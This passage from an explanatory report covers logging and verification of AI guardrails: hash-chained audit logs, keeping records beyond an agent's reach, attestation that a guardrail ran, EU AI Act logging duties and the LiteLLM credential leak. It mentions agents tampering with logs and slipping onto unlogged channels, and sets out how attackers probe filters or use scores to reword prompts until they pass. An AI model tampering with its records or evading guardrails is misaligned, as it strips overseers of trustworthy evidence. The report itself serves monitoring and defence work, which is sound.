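Three problems can leave the chain intact.

- The system never wrote the event. If a violation occurred at 11:01 and the guardrail had crashed, entries 1 to 3 would still form a valid chain.
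- Someone cut off the end. Without entry 3, the first two entries are still consistent with each other, and nothing in them shows that a third one existed.
- The owner rebuilt the chain. After changing entry 2, the owner can compute its new hash, put that hash into entry 3, and recompute entry 3's hash as well.

Rebuilding a chain is fast. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system in which writing a chained entry added about 48 microseconds. At that speed, an owner could rewrite a million entries in less than a minute. Some systems also sign entries with a secret key, which prevents anyone without the key from rebuilding the chain. But the owner usually has the key, so signatures offer little protection if the owner is dishonest.

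### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The usual way to guard against tampering by the owner is to give the latest hash to someone the owner doesn't control. In the example, the bank might send 30d2 to an outside auditor at 11:10. The hash tells the auditor nothing about the bank's customers, but it commits the bank to all three entries because each hash depends on all the earlier ones. If the bank later changes an entry and rebuilds the chain, the third entry will have a different hash. If the bank removes entry 3, no entry will match the auditor's hash.

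| Problem | Chain alone | Chain with an outside copy of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry without rebuilding the chain | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes an entry from the middle without rebuilding the chain | Detected | Detected |
| Someone removes the last entries | Not detected | Detected if the outsider already had a later hash |
| The owner rebuilds the chain | Not detected | Detected for entries covered by the outside hash |
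| The system never wrote the event | Not detected | Not detected |

The hash protects entries only once the outsider has received it. A bank that sends one every night can rewrite the day's entries before sending it, while sending one every minute leaves much less time for changes. Investigators also have to get the hash directly from the outsider, because the bank could give them a replacement that matches an altered log.

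The outsider can also be a public ledger, with copies held on many independent computers. Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, a system that groups entries and can publish one hash for each group. In tests on artificial data, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and "forks", in which someone creates two competing versions of the log.

None of this corrects an entry that was wrong from the start. Even if Copilot's incomplete entries had been in a hash chain, with every hash stored outside Microsoft, the file names would still have been missing.

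### Keeping the log away from the system it records

Agents have already tried to tamper with logs, so a monitored system should not be able to write to its own record. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping audit trails in an append-only store, where software can add entries but not edit or delete them. This isn't enough if the agent decides what to add, because it could add false entries or leave some out.

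In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the software around the model writes each record as content moves between the model and its tools, memory or files. The record goes to a separate store that the agent can't modify. The model never reports its own actions to the log, so a mistaken or dishonest account from the model doesn't change the log.

Separation also prevents accidental losses. Some agent systems can undo a failed task by restoring files and conversation history to an earlier state. If the log is among those files, restoring them deletes the entries about the failure. Similarly, if a customer approves one payment and the agent retries the task after a crash, the system may reuse the stored approval unless a separate store records that the payment has gone through.

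An agent that can't edit the log might still act without being recorded. Shah and Kathrotia say their design doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent to an unlogged communication channel, or from flooding the system with so many events that it drops some. Comparing the log with records from the network or the tools' own servers could reveal activity on an unlogged channel. The design also assumes that the operator doesn't rewrite the store and that nobody has compromised the software that writes the records. An operator who wants outsiders to trust the log therefore also needs something like the outside hash.

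### Proving that a guardrail ran

Someone who uses another developer's agent usually can't see its logs and has to trust the developer's claim that a guardrail is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this claim in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They consider a developer who claims to use a particular guardrail but skips it, changes it or sets it up incorrectly. Publishing the whole system isn't a realistic solution, because the developer may have good reasons to keep the agent's instructions secret.

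Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware or cloud platform can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran there.

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls if it has any.
2. The protected environment loads this program and computes a hash of its code, called a measurement.
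3. The program then loads the developer's private agent, which is not part of the measurement and stays secret.
4. When a user sends a message, the program runs the agent with the guardrail and produces a response. The environment signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the message and response.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and compares the other hash with the message and response.

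If all three checks succeed, the user knows that the public program produced this response to this message. The user still has to trust the company that runs the protected environment. In the experiments, this was Amazon, whose cloud service measured the code and held the signing key.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected every change. This shows that the basic checks work, but the researchers made these changes themselves to confirm that they had built the system correctly. A skilled attacker would instead look for a flaw in the wrapper program. For example, if the program let the private agent run commands inside the protected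 environment, the agent might be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, with no executable code.

Running the guardrail and the agent in the protected environment took 25% to 38% longer. With one set of test messages, the average time to generate a response rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Creating an attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic server at $0.0104. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which many businesses could still afford.

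The attestation doesn't cover what happens on other companies' servers. In these tests, the wrapper program sent text to an outside service that ran Llama Guard, the classifier used as the content guardrail. A user could verify that the program sent the text, but would have to trust the service to run the right model.

A guardrail can run correctly and still perform poorly. On the unsafe items in the same tests, the content guardrail had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54. In a set with 100 unsafe items, it would catch about 54, miss about 46, and wrongly flag about 38 harmless items. Each miss could come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof of execution as a proof of safety.

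Publishing the guardrail's code creates a further risk, because a dishonest developer can study it and try different wordings until harmful content gets through. The developer of a financial news agent could give misleading advice this way, and each answer would still have a genuine attestation. Jin and colleagues recommend that users ask for proofs only of guardrails that have done well in public testing. This would help with weak guardrails but wouldn't stop a determined developer from finding wording that gets past the guardrail.

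Each attestation also covers only one response, so a developer could use the protected environment for users who ask for proof and a cheaper server without a guardrail for everyone else. To rule this out, an auditor would have to compare the number of valid attestations with an independent count of the agent's responses.

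## What must be kept, who may see it, and what can it leak?

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to log what some AI systems do and to keep those logs for at least six months. It doesn't require a record for each guardrail, and its main logging duties don't start until December 2027. Until then, most deployers decide for themselves what to keep, and each extra field they record may help an investigator but can also leak.

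### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk AI systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A bank's assistant that explains failed payments would probably not be high-risk, but one that assesses loan applicants would be. Many chatbots with guardrails are therefore outside these rules.

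Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention guardrails, verdicts or thresholds.

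A block is often relevant to risk, for example when a guardrail finds hidden instructions in a job application. A check that timed out is arguably just as relevant. But the text leaves open whether a log must include checks that passed. A company could log each request, answer and error, leave out the passed checks, and still argue that it complied.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. For example, a log might show that a manager approved rejecting a job applicant, but not whether the manager looked at the application first. Recording delegation and oversight fits the purpose of Article 12, which doesn't list them, so a regulator could accept logs without them.

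### Who has to keep the logs

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site that reproduces the text. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period, and banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

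Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a bank builds a loan assistant on a model from Anthropic and puts the assistant into service under its own name, the bank is the provider of the high-risk system and Anthropic is a supplier. If the bank's log includes the refusal category it receives from Anthropic's classifier, the bank must keep it. But the bank can't keep a classifier score that Anthropic never sends, and Article 19 doesn't directly require Anthropic to keep that score for the bank.

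Article 25 partly fills this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The bank could use that agreement to ask for classifier versions or notice of changes. The duty doesn't apply to free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models, so it wouldn't cover an open-source guardrail library. This exemption matters less because a bank that runs the library itself can record the library's settings and verdicts.

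### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Its stated reasons were mainly that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
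| Keeping logs (Article 19) | Provider | Same dates |
| Keeping logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Same dates |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Explaining decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |

The *Article 12* and *Article 19* pages on artificialintelligenceact.eu give the same dates for those articles. The site still lists 2 August 2026 for incident reports (Article 73) and explanations (Article 86), which is misleading in practice. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, a working paper from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, noted that postponing the classification rules in Article 6 also affects Article 86, because no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The final regulation postponed the same rules, so Articles 73 and 86 probably have no practical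 effect before December 2027 either.

A system already on the market when the logging rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. For example, a bank that launched its loan assistant in November 2027 could keep running it without the required logs, but the bank would have to judge whether a later change, such as a new guardrail, was significant. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission may also limit the logging duties for some products under Annex I where other EU laws give equivalent protection.

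From 2 December 2026, under the Omnibus, the Act will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider must have adequate safeguards against such output if it is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. The Omnibus's introductory text lists "runtime prompt guardrails" as an example. Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such output.

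This doesn't require a record of every block, but without any records a provider would struggle to show that a guardrail works. The provider must also correct observed or reported misuse, including ways around the guardrail. It could keep the prompt, the check's version and the result but not the image, since possessing child sexual abuse material is usually a crime.

### Incident reports and explanations

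Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists a general limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can file an incomplete report and complete it later.

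A blocked violation would rarely be a serious incident, because the guardrail prevented the harm. A missed violation is more likely to cause one, but it leaves no violation record. A company that keeps only violation records could therefore have little evidence for its reports on serious incidents.

The article also requires a provider investigating an incident it has reported to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wants to test a stricter threshold should therefore save the original configuration and work on a copy.

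Under Article 26, deployers who have reason to think that normal use of the system may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. A sudden rise in confirmed violations could be such a reason. This duty gives deployers some incentive not to look closely at their records, although the same article requires them to monitor the system.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (September 2025) invited comments on how Article 73 should fit with other reporting rules. One overlap is with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A bank whose assistant showed a customer someone else's account number might have to report a data breach within 72 hours, even if the assistant was not high-risk.

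According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, people have a right to an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt.

A rejected loan applicant could therefore ask how the assistant's assessment affected the bank's decision. The bank wouldn't normally have to list every check that ran. But if a guardrail had removed the applicant's proof of income before the model assessed the loan, the bank would struggle to give a meaningful explanation without mentioning the removal. The violation record would help the bank explain the removal, but not why the model gave the remaining evidence a low score.

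### Standards and outside audits

A technical standard could settle some of what Article 12 leaves open, such as which events to log and in what form. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after release. That deadline is three months before the first logging duties start, which leaves companies little time to redesign logs they have already built.

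In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Those audits will be able to establish more about a guardrail if auditors receive unflagged traffic as well as violation records.

### Five views of the same block

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks the company's AI assistant how a piece of malware damaged a client's computers. The assistant runs on Claude Fable 5, and one of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocks the request. Each party sees a different part of the event.

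| Who | What they usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | A refusal, perhaps with a reason | Whether the model or a guardrail refused |
| Developer calling the API | The stop reason "refusal", the category "cyber" and a sentence of explanation | The score, the threshold and the words that triggered the block |
| The insurer's staff | The same fields, plus the question, retrieved documents and results of the insurer's own checks, if the insurer stored them | Anthropic's internal records |
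| Outside auditor | Whatever the insurer and Anthropic agree to supply | Anything they withhold |
| Regulator | Nothing about a routine block; after a serious incident, a report and any records it requests | Most ordinary false positives |

The insurer's software mainly determines what the claims handler sees. It can show Anthropic's explanation or replace it with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A gateway such as Redpanda's may present the block as the model's own reply.

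Developers don't always get a useful reason either, as LaBossiere found when the list of filters came back empty.

The GDPR gives people in the EU a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which would normally include a violation record linked to their account. The company can withhold some details to protect other people or trade secrets, so the user might receive the violation's category and time but not the guardrail's threshold.

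Auditors depend heavily on cooperation, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did when they requested transcripts from OpenAI, whereas a regulator can demand evidence. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office will supervise most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect companies, order them to supply information, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if they refuse. A national authority would normally supervise a bank that builds an assistant on another company's model.

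These powers help only if the records still exist. A regulator that requests a log eight months after a false positive may find that the deployer lawfully deleted it two months earlier.

### Lessons from the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies to explain individual moderation decisions, and it does so on a very large scale. Online services that store users' content must send a statement of reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible, or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule involved, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal.

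Online platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms started in September 2023 and most others had to start in 2024, but small companies are exempt.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. That is about 3.5 million decisions a day, so recording each decision is technically possible even at this scale. But the researchers also compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a substantial share of the data was inconsistent. Records from X had the most inconsistencies.

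*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023. It found some gains in transparency but concluded that the database's structure left platforms too much discretion over what to disclose. Guardrail logs have a similar weakness. Most fields in Microsoft's tracing format are optional, so a company could produce millions of valid records that explain very little.

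The database also contains only decisions to restrict something, so, like a log of violations, it omits the harmful content that a platform missed. On a public platform, outsiders can partly fill this gap by sampling posts that are still visible, as Wei and colleagues did on Reddit. They can't sample private conversations with an AI assistant, so they would learn even less about missed violations from a public database of guardrail blocks.

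The comparison with social media moderation fails in other ways too. Someone whose post is removed wanted others to see it and can ask the platform to restore it, but a guardrail often blocks text that the model wrote, and the user may only want an answer to the original question. An appeal that takes a week is little help if they need that answer today. The block could also come from the deployer, a cloud platform or the model's provider, whereas a social media platform normally makes its own moderation decisions. A private assistant usually doesn't publish users' content, so it wouldn't count as an online platform with a duty to file statements.

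The notice to the affected person is probably the part most worth copying. A deployer could tell the user that an automated check stopped the request, name its category, and offer a way to report a mistake. Publishing each decision would add less, because the records would be hard to verify without the conversations, and including those would expose private text.

### Telling users which rule fired

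People who know why a guardrail stopped them can correct a misunderstanding or report a false positive. The claims handler could explain that she is investigating damage from malware. If she isn't told the reason, she might assume that the model doesn't know the answer, or rewrite the wrong part of her question. Telling people that a guardrail stopped them also rules out hidden restrictions, such as those Anthropic first planned for developers of competing AI models.

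The argument against giving details is that attackers can use them to get past the guardrail. How much they gain depends on the kind of detail.

Suppose a simple filter blocks a message because of one of its 16 phrases. If the notice identifies the phrase, the attacker can change it immediately. If the notice says only "blocked", the attacker can still find the phrase in four attempts by sending half of the phrases, seeing whether the filter blocks them, and repeatedly halving the half that contains the trigger. Hiding the phrase therefore slows the attacker only slightly, while an honest user who doesn't know this method may give up.

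A score can help an attacker more than a response that says only "blocked". If rewording a message lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.91, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the filter still blocks the message. Without the score, both versions look the same. An attacker could use the scores to keep revising the message until it passes, which is much harder without them when the guardrail evaluates the whole conversation.

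Naming a broad category such as "cyber" gives away less than either, because most people who ask for help with an attack already know that their request concerns cybersecurity. The category can still help an attacker if it reveals which of several checks they have failed to defeat, so there is a stronger case for withholding it on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons.

Repeated attempts also leave records, so a provider can limit the number of blocked requests from one account or look for many similar versions of the same message. But in the example with 16 phrases, the attacker would expect only about two of the four attempts to be blocked, which looks much like an honest user rephrasing a question. Attackers can also spread their attempts over several accounts.

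Providers strike this balance differently. The Claude API usually gives developers a category but no score, Foundry gives severity levels for its main harm categories, and with open-source guardrails even the code is public.

A reasonable compromise is to give users the violation category and a way to complain, and to give authorised staff the score and matched text. The auditor also needs the guardrail's threshold and version. This withholds details that would help attackers without hiding that the guardrail exists, but it works only while the staff's records stay private.

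### How LiteLLM's guardrail logs exposed credentials

LiteLLM is gateway software that passes requests from applications to many AI models. In March 2026, its developers disclosed that guardrail logging could expose the passwords and keys that applications use to identify themselves. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) rated the problem high severity.

LiteLLM keeps internal data about each request, including its headers, which are extra fields sent with the message. The authorisation header can contain an API key, and anyone who copies the key may be able to make requests in its owner's name and at its owner's expense. LiteLLM needs this data while it handles the request but isn't meant to log it.

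The leak happened in four steps.

1. A deployer added a custom guardrail, which received the full request data.
2. The guardrail returned all of that data when it finished, although it needed to return only its result.
3. LiteLLM prepared the returned data for logging but didn't remove the headers.
4. The keys went, as readable text, into LiteLLM's spending logs and into OpenTelemetry traces.

Administrators with access to the spending logs could see the keys, as could anyone with access to the system that stored the traces or to any other monitoring tool that received the same data. In many companies, engineers need traces for routine debugging, so people who had no reason to hold the keys could have seen them.

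The bug didn't let outsiders bypass LiteLLM's login checks, and the guardrails kept working, so a test of whether they blocked harmful requests would have passed. To find the leak, someone would have had to examine what the guardrails wrote to the log, for example by sending a request with a fake key and then searching every log and trace for it.

LiteLLM fixed the problem and advised users to install version 1.82.3 or later. It also told those with affected guardrails to check for logs or traces from the period, replace any keys that might have appeared in them, and restrict access to the logs and traces. The report lists the incident's duration as unknown and does not give the number of affected customers.

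A company that had kept its traces for six months might have had six months' worth of keys exposed. Deleting traces after a week left fewer keys exposed, but the company could no longer check which ones had appeared earlier, so it would have to replace every key that might have passed through the guardrail.

A logger can reduce the risk of leaks by copying only a few approved fields, such as the guardrail's name, version, verdict and action. Removing known secrets from a larger record is less reliable, because the software has to anticipate every place a secret could appear.

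### What else a violation record can reveal

Guardrails flag sensitive content, so their records tend to concentrate it. A month of ordinary conversations might contain a few hundred mentions of suicide, fraud or medical conditions. A log of flagged messages puts them in one place, sorted by category, which makes the log an attractive target for a thief.

A violation record can still cause harm after the text is removed. An entry such as "user 4417, self-harm, high" may reveal something about a person's health. It may also be false, as it was when Azure's self-harm filter blocked Donoher's harmless prompt. If a company stored a similar flag under an employee's name, a manager who saw it could draw a wrong and damaging conclusion. At the 15% precision in the earlier hypothetical audit, about 85% of the flagged people would have done nothing the guardrail was looking for.

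Records can also leak sensitive information about the deployer's guardrail. A prompt logged for a language-model judge may contain the exact rules and examples the judge uses, and a list of violations the guardrail missed shows how to get past it. Companies that share such records with an auditor or vendor should restrict access to them as carefully as they do for personal data.

### Protecting the records without making them useless

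Redaction replaces sensitive text with a label, such as "[account number]". It works well when an engineer only needs to know that a check found a number, but it removes the evidence needed to decide whether the check was right.

Replacing each value with a consistent code keeps more information. If the same account number always becomes "account-A17", an investigator can follow it from a retrieved document to a tool call and then the final answer without seeing the number. The company has to store the list that links codes to real numbers separately.

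Someone can sometimes recover hashed text by hashing likely guesses and looking for a match, even though the hash doesn't directly reveal the text. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can test within minutes.

This creates a weakness in the bank's invented record of the builder's payment, which stores a hash of the assistant's original answer and refers to the redacted version that the customer received. Only eight digits are missing from the redacted answer, so anyone who has it and the full hash could try each possible number in the gap, hash the result and stop when it matches. The bank can prevent this by using a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, and keeping the key from people who can read the log. An authorised investigator could still use the key to confirm that a stored answer is the right one.

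Separate storage lets the bank keep the original answer while limiting who can read it. Most engineers would see only the check, verdict, version and action. A reviewer with a reason to see the text could open it through a system that records the access. This adds work to each investigation, and the limits fail if another part of the software also writes the text to an ordinary trace, as happened with keys in LiteLLM.

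Deleting records sooner limits how much can leak at any one time, but it also destroys evidence of problems that take a long time to discover. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026. If it had deleted all records after 30 days, it would still have had the alert of 27 June but would have lost the transcripts from late May, when a team first saw an agent using a message board. Keeping records for six months would have preserved both.

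A company can keep different parts of a record for different lengths of time. The bank could keep the versions, verdicts and actions for six months, delete most message text after 30 days, and suspend deletion as soon as someone suspects an incident. Where Article 12 applies, the bank would first have to decide whether any of the text was part of the log the law requires it to keep.

Deleting text quickly also makes it harder to measure missed violations, because an auditor needs to read conversations that no guardrail flagged. The bank could draw a random sample each month, have people label it before the 30 days end, and keep the labels after deleting the text. An auditor could then estimate recall for past months but couldn't correct a labelling mistake or apply a new version of the policy. A small, well-protected sample of full conversations might be worth keeping longer for that reason.

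### What zero-retention contracts leave behind

Some model providers offer "zero retention" contracts, under which they don't store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals often want these contracts because an employee or thief at the provider can't read text the provider never stored. But "zero retention" usually refers only to content, so the provider may still keep some information about the request.

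In 2025, OpenAI normally kept abuse-monitoring records for up to 30 days. These could contain prompts, answers and classifier results. A zero-retention arrangement removed customer content from them. Anthropic's zero-retention terms at the time allowed it to keep safety classifier results to enforce its usage policy, and to make exceptions to comply with the law or combat misuse. A provider might therefore know that a classifier had flagged an account 40 times without being able to read any of the flagged messages.

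That is enough to notice a pattern, but not to tell whether the flags were correct. The provider also can't run a better classifier over the old messages, as OpenAI did with its stored transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. A customer who complains about a false positive has to supply the text.

The contract doesn't cover copies outside the provider's systems. The same prompt may remain in the deployer's application, a gateway's log, a tracing service or the mailbox of an employee who forwarded the answer. A deployer that wants the text deleted everywhere has to check each of these. Once Article 26 applies, though, a deployer of a high-risk system will have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

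A bank with a zero-retention contract should therefore decide in advance whether to keep its own encrypted copies of blocked requests, even if only for 30 days. If it doesn't, there may be no copy of the request to examine if a customer complains the next morning.
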